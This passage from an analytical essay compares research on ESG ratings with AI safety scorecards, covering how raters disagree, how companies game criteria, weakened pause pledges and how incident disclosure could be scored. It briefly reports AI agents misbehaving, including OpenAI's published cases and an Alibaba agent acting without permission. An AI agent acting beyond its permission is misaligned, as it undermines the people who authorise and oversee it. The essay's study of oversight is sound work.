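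ESG funds with Morningstar's Low Carbon label did somewhat better. They held companies with slightly lower direct emissions per dollar of revenue, although the difference was only marginally significant. Morningstar awards the label using risk scores that take emissions into account, which partly explains the result. This suggests that a rating can track an outcome if the rater includes the outcome in the score.

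### Promises and later performance

Ratings that follow disclosure could be justified if companies later keep the promises they make. Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, examined this with data on 9,130 companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022. They divided 169 ESG measures into "aspirations", which cover reports, policies, targets and protocols, such as a safety training programme, and "performance", which covers controversies and results such as injuries and emissions.

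The method compares companies in pairs to avoid choosing weights. A steelmaker with lower emissions and fewer injuries than another ranks higher on performance. If it has lower emissions but more injuries, the pair is left unranked, because ranking them would require deciding how many injuries count as much as a tonne of carbon. A company's score depends on how many companies in its industry it outranks, minus how many outrank it.

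Bams and van der Kroft checked their scores against US government data on heavy industry. Companies that released more toxic chemicals had lower performance scores, as they should, but aspiration scores were unrelated to toxic releases. Companies with larger environmental fines had higher aspiration scores, perhaps because they responded to the fines by announcing new commitments.

They then compared both scores with four commercial ratings. The table shows how many standard deviations each rating changes when a company's aspiration or performance score rises by one standard deviation.

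| Rater | Higher aspirations | Better performance |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | +0.39 | No clear change |
| FTSE | +0.55 | No clear change |
| S&P | +0.55 | −0.03 |
| Sustainalytics | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Companies with policies and targets for carbon dioxide had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale than companies without them. Actual emissions had no detectable effect on three of the four ratings. In the fourth, from S&P, a 1% cut in emissions was associated with an increase of 0.00021 points. At that rate, a company that halved its emissions would gain about 0.015 points, far less than the difference associated with having policies and targets.

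The word "aspirations" may make these results sound worse than they are. A safety training programme is a real action by a company, and a rater has good reason to give credit for it before injuries fall. At an AI company, testing a model for bioweapons risks would probably count as an aspiration under this scheme, because the test doesn't itself make the model safer. The ratings may therefore reflect a mixture of documents and real safety work, but they don't reflect results.

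Bams and van der Kroft have also changed their minds about whether companies keep their promises. An earlier version of their paper, *Tilting the wrong firms?* (2022), used data on 7,232 companies up to 2020. They concluded that promises had not led to better performance even 15 years later, and called the ratings inflated. They calculated that a portfolio of the best-rated 10% of companies in each industry would have had 40% higher emissions than the market. People who cite the paper for "empty promises" are citing a conclusion that Bams and van der Kroft have since dropped.

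In the 2026 version, aspirations from the previous four years do predict better performance, especially the most recent ones. The link is much stronger for green investment than for direct emissions, which often can't fall until a company replaces expensive equipment. For labour practices, business ethics and privacy, Bams and van der Kroft found little sign that aspirations led to improvement.

Companies may have only recently started to carry out their commitments. But a company could also announce a target once it already expects to meet it, in which case the target would predict the improvement without causing it. Either way, the rating could help an investor find companies that are about to improve but mislead someone who wants to know which companies do the least harm today.

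### Large companies and missing data

Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019) found in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* that a company's Asset4 ESG score rose with its size, its resources for providing ESG data and the amount of data available about it. They attribute this to legitimacy, since large, visible companies are under more pressure to show that they meet society's expectations. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the scores are unfair, because large companies may also be able to afford better safety staff.

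The way a rater treats missing data can give one company a higher score than another whose conduct is just as good. Suppose two companies deserve 70% on each of ten items. The larger one reports on all ten, while the smaller one has the staff to report on only six. If the rater scores missing items as zero, the larger company gets 70% and the smaller one gets 42%. *Sustainability Matters*, a study of size and reporting biases in sustainability scores, points out that many rating methods favour large companies in this way.

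Ignoring missing items would give both companies 70%, but it would also let a company raise its average by withholding its worst results. A rater can't avoid both problems without finding out why the information is missing. The transparency index does a little of this by giving credit to companies that explain why they don't have their energy figures.

Refinitiv, which took over Asset4's data, said it had minimised the size bias. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) repeated the earlier analysis on the new database and found that the bias remained. *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary of their work by the asset manager Mirova, says the bias had grown since 2019.

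*The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) reports that larger companies scored higher with every rater in the study, but by different amounts. Within many combinations of rater and industry, there was no significant relationship between company size and score. Some of the advantage probably comes from the rubrics, because it shouldn't depend so much on the rater if large companies scored well only because they behave better.

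### Why raters disagree

ESG raters often give the same company very different scores. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020) examines why, using ratings from KLD, Sustainalytics, Vigeo Eiris, RobecoSAM, Asset4 and MSCI. It sorts the raters' indicators into a common set of categories, then divides the disagreement into three parts: scope (which categories a rater covers), measurement (how the rater scores each category) and weight (how much each category counts).

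Suppose two raters score a clothing company out of 10. The first covers emissions and labour practices, weights them equally, and judges labour practices by staff turnover. The second also covers lobbying, gives labour practices half of the total weight, and judges them by the number of labour cases against the company. MIT Sloan uses this difference between turnover and labour cases as an example of how raters can measure the same thing differently. We can get from the first score to the second by changing the topics covered, the measure and the weights one at a time.

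| Step | Emissions | Labour | Lobbying | Total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater | 8 (weight 1/2) | 6 (1/2) | Not covered | 7.0 | |
| Judge labour by court cases | 8 (1/2) | 2 (1/2) | Not covered | 5.0 | Measurement: −2.0 |
| Add lobbying | 8 (1/3) | 2 (1/3) | 2 (1/3) | 4.0 | Scope: −1.0 |
| Give labour half the weight | 8 (1/4) | 2 (1/2) | 2 (1/4) | 3.5 | Weight: −0.5 |

(Making the changes in another order would divide the gap a little differently.)

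Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement between the real ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. MIT Sloan's account of the research gives slightly different figures, 50% for measurement and 13% for weight, but the order is the same.

Weights still affect companies' incentives, but the low figure suggests that scorecard publishers should put more effort into deciding what counts as evidence of a good test than into debating weights.

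Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories. If a rater thinks well of the clothing company, it may score both its water use and its labour practices more generously than other raters do. This resembles the halo effect that could influence the Safety Index's panel. A company's high scores in six categories may therefore be weaker evidence than they look, because they aren't six independent judgements.

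The way raters treat missing data can create a rater effect even without biased analysts. A rater that scores missing data as zero will give a company that discloses little lower scores in every category, while one that fills gaps with the industry average will not. The difference would look like a general dislike of the company.

When ESG raters disagree, it is hard to tell which one is right. People can check a credit rating against whether the borrower repays, but *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg 2025) points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. Two raters can disagree because one has made a mistake or because they care about different things.

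### When disclosure increases disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about ESG, although more information might be expected to bring raters closer together.

The result holds for changes within the same company as well as for differences between companies. Serafeim, Sikochi and their co-author also used laws that made ESG disclosure mandatory at different times. They compared the change in disagreement for companies that had to start reporting with the change for companies that didn't. Because the companies hadn't chosen when the laws would take effect, this comparison is better evidence that disclosure caused the disagreement.

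Disclosure can increase disagreement among ESG raters, probably because they have to interpret what a company publishes, as the title of the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About* suggests. If a factory publishes no injury figures, two raters may give it the same low default score. Once it reports 12 injuries, one rater might score it well because it had 20 the year before, while the other might mark it down because a competitor had five.

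Christensen and colleagues found that ESG raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. This makes sense because raters can easily agree that a safety policy exists, but they need a standard of comparison to decide whether 12 injuries is a good result.

Agreement between raters is a poor test of whether a scorecard is valid. A publisher could increase agreement most easily by dropping the indicators on test results and asking only whether documents exist, but raters would then learn less about risk. Disagreement can still come from careless work, so publishers should show where their raters disagree and why, instead of treating all disagreement as error.

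### What companies do when the criteria change

Companies pay close attention to what raters score. Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, used data from a leading rater that sometimes changed the weights of its criteria. When the rater gave a criterion more weight, companies' reported performance on it improved within the same month.

A company can send the rater another document within a few weeks, but rebuilding a factory or retraining its workforce takes longer. Cornaggia found no evidence that the reported improvements predicted real changes in behaviour. The effect was stronger for companies that had more to gain from a better score because their investors or customers cared about ESG. Cornaggia attributes the improvements to companies' influence over their ratings when they can engage with the rater during the process.

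Most AI scorecards also let companies engage with the raters in some way. Quick score gains from these exchanges are less concerning in the transparency index, which is meant to encourage disclosure. In a safety score, a fast rise after the criteria change would be a warning sign.

Mirova also summarises research that separates companies' apparent environmental performance (what they claim) from their real performance (what they do). Apparent performance rose by about 40% between 2015 and 2023, while real performance stayed roughly flat. LSEG's ESG scores, the successor to Refinitiv's, had a correlation of 0.57 with apparent performance and −0.26 with real performance. Large polluters may have more reason to write about the environment, as the cheap talk studies also suggest, so the negative correlation doesn't show that a good score makes a company behave worse.

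In the same research, the gap between claims and performance was smaller for companies followed by more financial analysts, especially among small companies and heavy emitters. Analysts may notice false claims, which would make exaggeration riskier. If so, the effect of disclosure depends partly on whether anyone reads it closely.

### Evidence that disclosure can change conduct

George Serafeim, one of Christensen's co-authors, is more optimistic. He argues in *ESG: Hyperboles and Reality*, for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that reporting can change companies' behaviour, and cites studies by She (2020) and by Downar and colleagues (2021). But he also points out that making companies publish their executives' pay has done little to restrain it. Most ESG reporting has covered activities rather than outcomes, so it may be a poor test of what disclosure can do.

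This evidence is about disclosure, not ratings. A law that makes every company publish the same emissions figure lets investors, journalists and neighbours compare companies directly, but a rating that adds points for having an emissions policy doesn't give them that figure. Someone could therefore support mandatory reporting of AI test results and still doubt that a scorecard should give many points for reporting them.

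Investors' money may also encourage real improvement. Bams and van der Kroft found that investors who had signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment bought more of a company's shares when its aspirations rose, but not when its performance improved. Among companies that were neither leaders nor complete laggards on sustainability, an increase of one standard deviation in these investors' ownership was followed by 7.1% more patents for technologies that limit climate change. Shareholders also required a return about 0.27 percentage points lower, which makes it cheaper for a company to raise money.

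Patents are harder to produce than policies, so this is some of the better evidence that rewarding promises can lead to action. But the evidence is observational, and investors may be good at spotting companies that were about to innovate anyway. Bams and van der Kroft reduce this problem by using ownership from earlier years, but they don't claim to have removed it.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information despite the disagreement among raters, especially in their relationship with stock returns. But a score that helps predict returns could be measuring how investors feel about a company, or how well it handles risks to its own profits, rather than how much harm it does to other people.

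Even results about returns can depend on when a researcher downloaded the data. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) found widespread changes to Refinitiv's historical scores, and some tests produced different results with the rewritten data. Bams and van der Kroft left Refinitiv's own ratings out of their 2026 analysis for a related reason, though they still used its underlying data. AI scorecard publishers can easily prevent this problem by keeping every edition online and labelling corrections.

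### Regulating the raters

An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires ESG raters that operate in the EU to have authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, publish information about their methods, and manage conflicts of interest. It applies from July 2026. Raters can still choose their own indicators and weights.

That approach fits the advice of some of the researchers who documented the disagreement. Berg supports standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how raters interpret them could hinder innovation. Berg, Jay and colleagues think standardising the ratings themselves would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could learn to manipulate.

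When raters publish their methods, investors can understand the scores, but companies can also work out which documents would raise them. Keeping the methods secret would prevent outsiders from judging whether the criteria are sensible. Raters can publish more safely if they choose indicators that are hard to satisfy without doing the work being measured.

The EU's conflict-of-interest rules for ESG raters would suit AI scorecards too. For example, an investor would probably want someone other than SaferAI to rate G42, since SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework.

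### What carries over to AI scorecards

AI scorecards cover too few companies for researchers to repeat most of these studies. With 9,130 companies, a researcher can detect a correlation of about 0.02 between scores and conduct. With the nine companies in the Safety Index, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation as strong as the −0.26 between LSEG's scores and real environmental performance would not be significant. Finding no clear correlation among AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that scores and conduct are unrelated, and a few unusual companies could easily produce a strong correlation.

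One advantage of a small group is that researchers can study each company in detail, which would be impractical with thousands. They can check what a company published before its score rose and whether its testing changed at the same time.

Measuring outcomes is a bigger obstacle. Factories emit measurable pollution every year, and in the United States heavy industry has to report its toxic releases to the government. AI companies have no audited equivalent. The most serious harm that safety frameworks are meant to prevent may happen once or never, so a company with no disasters could be careful or lucky. Researchers will have to rely more on evidence of practice, such as whether tests took place and whether safeguards resist attack.

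AI companies also change too fast for the methods used in the ESG studies. Bams and van der Kroft found that promises predicted performance over about four years, but safety frameworks date only from 2023. By the time anyone could test a 2026 framework the same way, the company might have rewritten it many times and replaced every model it covered. An AI company could also train a more dangerous model within months, whereas a steelmaker's emissions usually change slowly.

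The publishers' motives differ as well. Commercial ESG raters sell their work to investors, which gives them a reason to cover thousands of companies cheaply. Nonprofits that rate a dozen AI companies can read every document and question the companies about what it says. But these nonprofits also have interests that could bias their ratings, because they depend on donors and some campaign for particular policies.

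The ESG findings about rubrics and company incentives transfer best to AI scorecards, because they don't depend on measuring pollution or on having thousands of companies. If an AI scorecard gives zero for missing information, companies with more policy staff will have an advantage, just as large companies do in ESG ratings. If a document can satisfy a new criterion, companies can produce one within weeks. A safety team needs longer than that to run a trial with novices and fix the problems it finds, so publishers should be suspicious when every company's testing score improves soon after the rules change.

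## Whether AI scorecards match company conduct

The available checks on AI scorecards are weaker because there are no government records like those ESG researchers use. We can see whether the scorecards agree with each other and whether companies kept the promises that earned them points.

### Google DeepMind and Meta under three scorecards

SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead.

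| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index 2026, overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| AI Safety Index 2026, Safety Frameworks only | C | C- |

Most of the difference comes from what the raters read. SaferAI scores only frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework commits more firmly to working out how a catastrophe could happen and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on words like "may". The other two scorecards also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards. One AI Lab Watch category covers whether a company has planned for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving hard. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% in that category, the highest of seven companies, and Meta 0%.

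SaferAI's one-point gap is too small to mean much, because a change of 25 percentage points on the criterion for halting development would close most of it.

Differences in scope don't explain the last row of the table. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions and some of its evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain, but its reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. They praised Google DeepMind for tying its security levels to standards from RAND, a research organisation, and criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers also graded newer versions of the frameworks. As with ESG ratings, raters who cover the same topics can judge the evidence differently.

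SaferAI and the Safety Index both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five companies they both cover, and differ only in the order of third and fourth. Two random rankings of five companies would match at least this closely only about 4% of the time. But the scorecards aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's evidence in the Safety Index. The index's Existential Safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so an omission from that list could affect both AI Lab Watch's scorecard and the index.

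AI Lab Watch weights its criteria and categories by how important they currently are. This should stop a company from making up for weak security with several minor documents, but the weights are one person's judgement and need regular updates. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect anything the companies have done since.

### The White House commitments

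In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and nine more signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

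Despite its title, the study measures what companies disclosed about their conduct. Wang and colleagues used only information the companies had published themselves, excluding leaks and news reports. A company scored zero on an indicator if it published nothing about it or if its documents showed too little.

That is a strict rule for promises that didn't include publication. Seven of the 30 indicators come from a commitment to report publicly on models. The companies never promised to publish evidence for the other 23. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, for example, but some of them may have had good security and kept quiet about it. Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help an attacker. They also point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably say more. (They give the average security score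 as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual results.)

Wang and colleagues scored other indicators more generously. Companies that don't make audio or image models got all four points for watermarking, worth 13% of the total, because the commitment didn't apply to them. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. Companies also got credit for a good step even if they did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

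The scorers agreed on 76% of their initial decisions, compared with 89% for the latest transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, for instance, doesn't specify how much money or authority they should get.

Eight of the 16 companies also appear in SaferAI's ratings.

| Company | White House study | SaferAI |
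|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies' scores are far apart, but their rankings correlate at about 0.86, which is high even for so few companies. The agreement could reflect how careful the companies are, or it could reflect the size of their policy teams, since both sets of raters worked from company documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments.

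### Following through

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition of the Safety Index, compares companies' practices with "emerging global standards". Its headline sounds like a finding about broken promises, but the index doesn't check promises one by one.

Outsiders can most easily tell that a company has broken a promise when the promise sets a deadline or names a document. On February 10, 2025, xAI said it would update its draft safety policy within three months. Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) reported that xAI had missed the deadline. In July, xAI broke another promise by releasing Grok 4 without a model card. It published the final safety policy in August.

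xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. According to Stelling and colleagues, the final version omitted them. Because the thresholds appeared only in a draft, xAI may not have broken a formal commitment by exceeding them. Still, a rater who read only the final framework would not have known that xAI had removed thresholds its newest model had already exceeded.

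A company can also publish the report it promised without showing that its model is safe. On a second website, AISafetyClaims.org, Stein-Perlman examined whether companies' test results supported their conclusions, and presented the findings in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

OpenAI said that its o3 model was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that level. It reported four biology tests. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results ruled out dangerous capabilities or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests on chemical and biological risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. It also mentioned open-ended testing by experts but gave no details.

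Some tests also underestimated what the models could do. Meta had tested its models' hacking skills without letting them use tools or reason step by step. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that the models weren't dangerous, but that its tests hadn't shown this. A scorecard indicator that rewards publishing hacking test results would have given Meta the same credit for its original tests as for good ones.

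Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* found a similar problem in a larger sample of 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports. Only 38% of the claims had good support. For safety claims the figure was 26%, and 28% had no support. Many of these documents came from a public site where anyone can upload a model, so the results may not apply to the largest companies.

Companies changed their main safety claims soon after Stein-Perlman's review. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how, by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. The companies now argued that their safeguards would prevent misuse. To check this, outsiders need evidence that the safeguards block harmful answers and that extremists can't steal the model weights,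 but companies publish very little about their protection against theft.

AISafetyClaims.org has had no update since September 2025. The Safety Index covers some of the same topics, and its 2026 reviewers found that no company had run trials measuring how much its flagship model helps people do dangerous things. Almost none had independent experts review their safety tests.

### How four companies weakened their pause pledges

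In the 2026 Safety Index, reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a firm commitment, but made protecting its model weights from hackers working for governments a recommendation.

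Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as a RAND security standard that RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

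GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI's researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old pledge had always depended on what competitors did. They disliked the change at first, then came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

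The other three companies also made their commitments more flexible. In *AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which has its own clause about competitors, "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Google DeepMind now allows itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's added risk with the risk from competitors' models. Safety Index reviewers said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments while narrowing the risks its framework covers.

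These companies have explained less. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's revisions. The usual defence is competitive pressure. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. That is a serious argument for coordinated rules, but it also means that a company's promise to pause becomes less reliable as competition increases.

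Dropping a firm promise could affect a company's safety work as well as the wording of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision, writes that an original goal of such policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says this partly succeeded, and that it built increasingly accurate filters to comply with its policy, which block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. If that account is right, a firm commitment led to safety work that a vague one might not have. Anthropic hopes its new public goals will have the same effect, although it says they are not hard commitments.

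### Whether a weaker framework can score higher

SaferAI's raters lowered xAI's and Google DeepMind's scores on the affected criteria when the companies weakened their frameworks. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils involved in governance, but the new version mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

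The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) includes SaferAI's governance scores from July 2025, before either revision. We can compare them with the scores in SaferAI's 2026 paper.

| Company | July 2025 | 2026 paper | Revised framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 49% | No |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | No |
| xAI | 23% | 16% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 11% | Yes |
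| Meta | 15% | 15% | No |

The two companies with revised frameworks had the largest falls. But OpenAI's score fell by three points without a revision, so some of the other changes may also come from raters changing their minds. (One passage in the paper gives xAI 19% and OpenAI 39%, which would make xAI's fall smaller.)

The total scores changed much less. xAI's fell from 18% to 16%, and Google DeepMind's stayed at 20%. Google DeepMind's new framework covers more dangers, which may have made up for the weaker wording elsewhere. It is the only one of the twelve frameworks that includes all four risk areas on SaferAI's checklist.

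Google DeepMind also kept a high score on one of the criteria where it had weakened its commitments. It had changed "will" to "may" in its statement about updating its safety arguments, but Stelling and colleagues still gave it 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards continue to work. That was the highest score of any company on that criterion, where the others had written even less.

A company could in principle remove its pause commitment and still raise its SaferAI score. The halting criterion is worth 3.25% of the total, and no company scored above 50% on it, so deleting the commitment would lower a company's score by at most about 1.6 points. If the company had no risk committee or risk officer, then describing a committee as good as G42's and an officer as good as Anthropic's would add about 1.4 and 0.6 points. The new framework would be longer and score slightly higher. The higher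 score wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because a committee and a risk officer might improve safety, but it wouldn't show that the company had dropped its commitment to pause.

Something like this seems to have happened in the Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+ in the December 2025 edition and a B- in the July 2026 edition, even though Anthropic had by then dropped its pause commitment. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's framework grade rose from a D+ to a C- after it published more detail about how it identifies risks, although reviewers thought it had also retreated on pausing.

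Anthropic's score may have risen by as little as 0.01 points, and the panel also had a new member. The new policy also has real improvements. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. The reports must explain why it went ahead with developing and releasing the models, and must cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. Outsiders can learn more from the new policy than from the old one, but it binds Anthropic less, and a single grade can't show both changes.

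### Candour about incidents

By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A scorecard that deducted a point for each published case would rank OpenAI below a company that had the same problems but disclosed none of them.

Adding or subtracting a point for each published incident can rank companies wrongly. Suppose company C has 20 incidents and publishes 19, company D has 60 and publishes none, and company E has five and publishes all of them. Subtracting a point per report puts D first, although it has the worst record and the least candour. Adding a point per report puts C above E, which has fewer incidents and hides none. The share of incidents published would measure candour more fairly, giving C 95%, D 0% and E 100%. But outsiders don't know how many incidents a company has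 had, and the company may not either, because it only counts the ones it notices.

A rater should be more suspicious of a company that reports no incidents if that company would expect to have many. If a company's agents cause an average of ten noticeable incidents a year, independently of each other, a year without any would happen by chance about once in 22,000 years. With an average of one, it would happen 37% of the time. A lack of reports therefore suggests that a company with millions of users isn't looking for incidents or isn't disclosing them, but it may mean very little for a small company.

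The Safety Index covers incidents in two domains. Current Harms includes how serious they were and how the company responded, and Information Sharing includes whether the company reports them to governments and other companies. An honest report could therefore lower one grade and raise the other. Reviewers can take candour into account. When one of Alibaba's AI agents acted without permission, they credited the company with addressing the problem properly and also praised its openness about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on June 3, so reviewers probably haven't yet considered most of OpenAI's cases.

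A fair comparison would score a reported incident by its severity and the company's response, and would treat an absence of reports as missing evidence rather than a good record. The largest penalty should go to a company that knew about a serious incident and left journalists or victims to reveal it. Otherwise, its best strategy would be to stay silent and hope that nobody found out. The scorecard would also need to define which incidents count, so that a company couldn't look candid by publishing dozens of trivial ones.

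The incident reports that California requires go to the state, so raters can't use them unless someone publishes them.

### How far the evidence can go

The scorecards rank the largest companies in a fairly similar order, but this doesn't show whether the top-ranked companies are safer. Only five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the 2026 Safety Index, and the raters rely on some of the same evidence. A better test would compare scores with evidence the raters hadn't seen, such as an auditor's later findings.

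Scorecards can also change the conduct they are meant to predict. Suppose a company gets an F for testing, the press criticises it, and it hires a good testing team the next year. A researcher who compared the first year's grades with the second year's conduct might conclude that the F was worthless, even though it was accurate when reviewers gave it and did some good. If there were thousands of companies, researchers could compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones, but with only nine, there are hardly any left to compare.

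The hardest problem is the lack of a common measure of risk. Companies decide for themselves what counts as an incident, and even the same test can give very different results. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 21% for a version of Claude that METR had scored at 51%. Anthropic said the figures were "not directly comparable" because of differences in infrastructure. The newer model Anthropic was assessing scored 24%, so the gap between the two evaluators was ten times the gap between the two models.

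Researchers can check whether a company kept individual promises, such as publishing a model card when it released a model, and can track how its wording changes between versions. They can't yet show that a company with a higher score poses less risk.

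## Scoring rules that would track risk reduction

There is no common measure of risk, but publishers can write rules that make it hard to earn points without doing safety work, mostly by changing what counts as evidence.

### Credit that depends on the evidence

A rubric can give less credit for a practice that a company merely claims than for one that somebody has checked. The rater scores the practice from 0 to 1 as if the company's account were true, then multiplies by a factor for the evidence. The factor might be 0.2 for a bare claim, 0.5 for one backed by documents that outsiders can examine, and 1 for one that an independent party has confirmed. A company that claims perfect tests but publishes nothing about them then gets 0.2, while a company with mediocre tests scored at 0.6 keeps that score if an auditor has confirmed them.

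In the example of companies A and B, a convincing account of a testing programme cost $200,000 and the programme itself cost $10 million. If the account counts as a bare claim, it now earns a fifth of the points for testing instead of all of them. Those points are still the cheapest, at $1 million per full point compared with $12.5 million for the remaining points. Companies would therefore still write the account first, but they would soon run out of points to earn that way.

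The factors here are guesses. A publisher could replace them with measurements by checking a random sample of claims for each edition. If half of the documented claims proved accurate, 0.5 would be a reasonable factor for documents. The publisher should also report the quality score and the evidence factor separately, since a total of 0.5 could mean excellent tests that nobody has checked or confirmed tests that are only half as good.

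### One indicator in four versions

The AI Safety Index has an indicator for outside testing before release, and six questions in the Future of Life Institute's company survey cover the subject. A publisher could write such an indicator in several ways. Suppose the publisher has to score two invented companies, Alder and Birch.

Alder publishes twelve pages about its outside testing, writing that a testing firm had the model for three weeks, including two weeks with the safeguards off, and found no serious problems. In fact, the safeguards were off for only two days, and the testers found a way to get instructions for making a weapon. Alder hadn't fixed this problem when it released the model.

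Birch publishes one page, which doesn't explain how its testers worked. They had the model for four weeks, including two without safeguards, and found two ways to get weapons instructions from it. Birch fixed both before release, and the testers confirmed the fixes.

The four versions of the indicator are:

- **Presence.** A company gets one point if anyone outside it tested the model before release.
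- **Graded quality.** A company gets a quarter of a point for each of four things: at least two weeks of access, at least one week without safeguards, a description detailed enough to judge, and no serious problem left unfixed at release. Raters rely on the company's account.
- **Required minimum.** A company can't get an overall grade above a D unless testers had at least two weeks of access, including one without safeguards. Raters again rely on the company's account.
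- **Verified result.** A company gets one point if the testers tell the raters directly that they had this access and that no serious problem they found remained at release.

| Version | Alder | Birch | Alder, if its account were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded quality | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Required minimum | Passes | Passes | D at most |
| Verified result | 0 | 1 | 0 |

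Grading quality from Alder's own account is worse than just asking whether testing took place, because it puts Alder ahead. If Alder had told the truth, both the quality score and the minimum would have favoured Birch. Alder could also mislead raters without lying outright, by writing that testers had access "over a three-week period, including to a version without safeguards". Many raters would assume this meant more than two days of access.

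Under the verified version, Birch loses no points when its testers find problems, so it has no reason to hire testers who won't find any. But Alder chose its testing firm, and a firm that hopes for more work from Alder may tell raters what Alder wants them to hear.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

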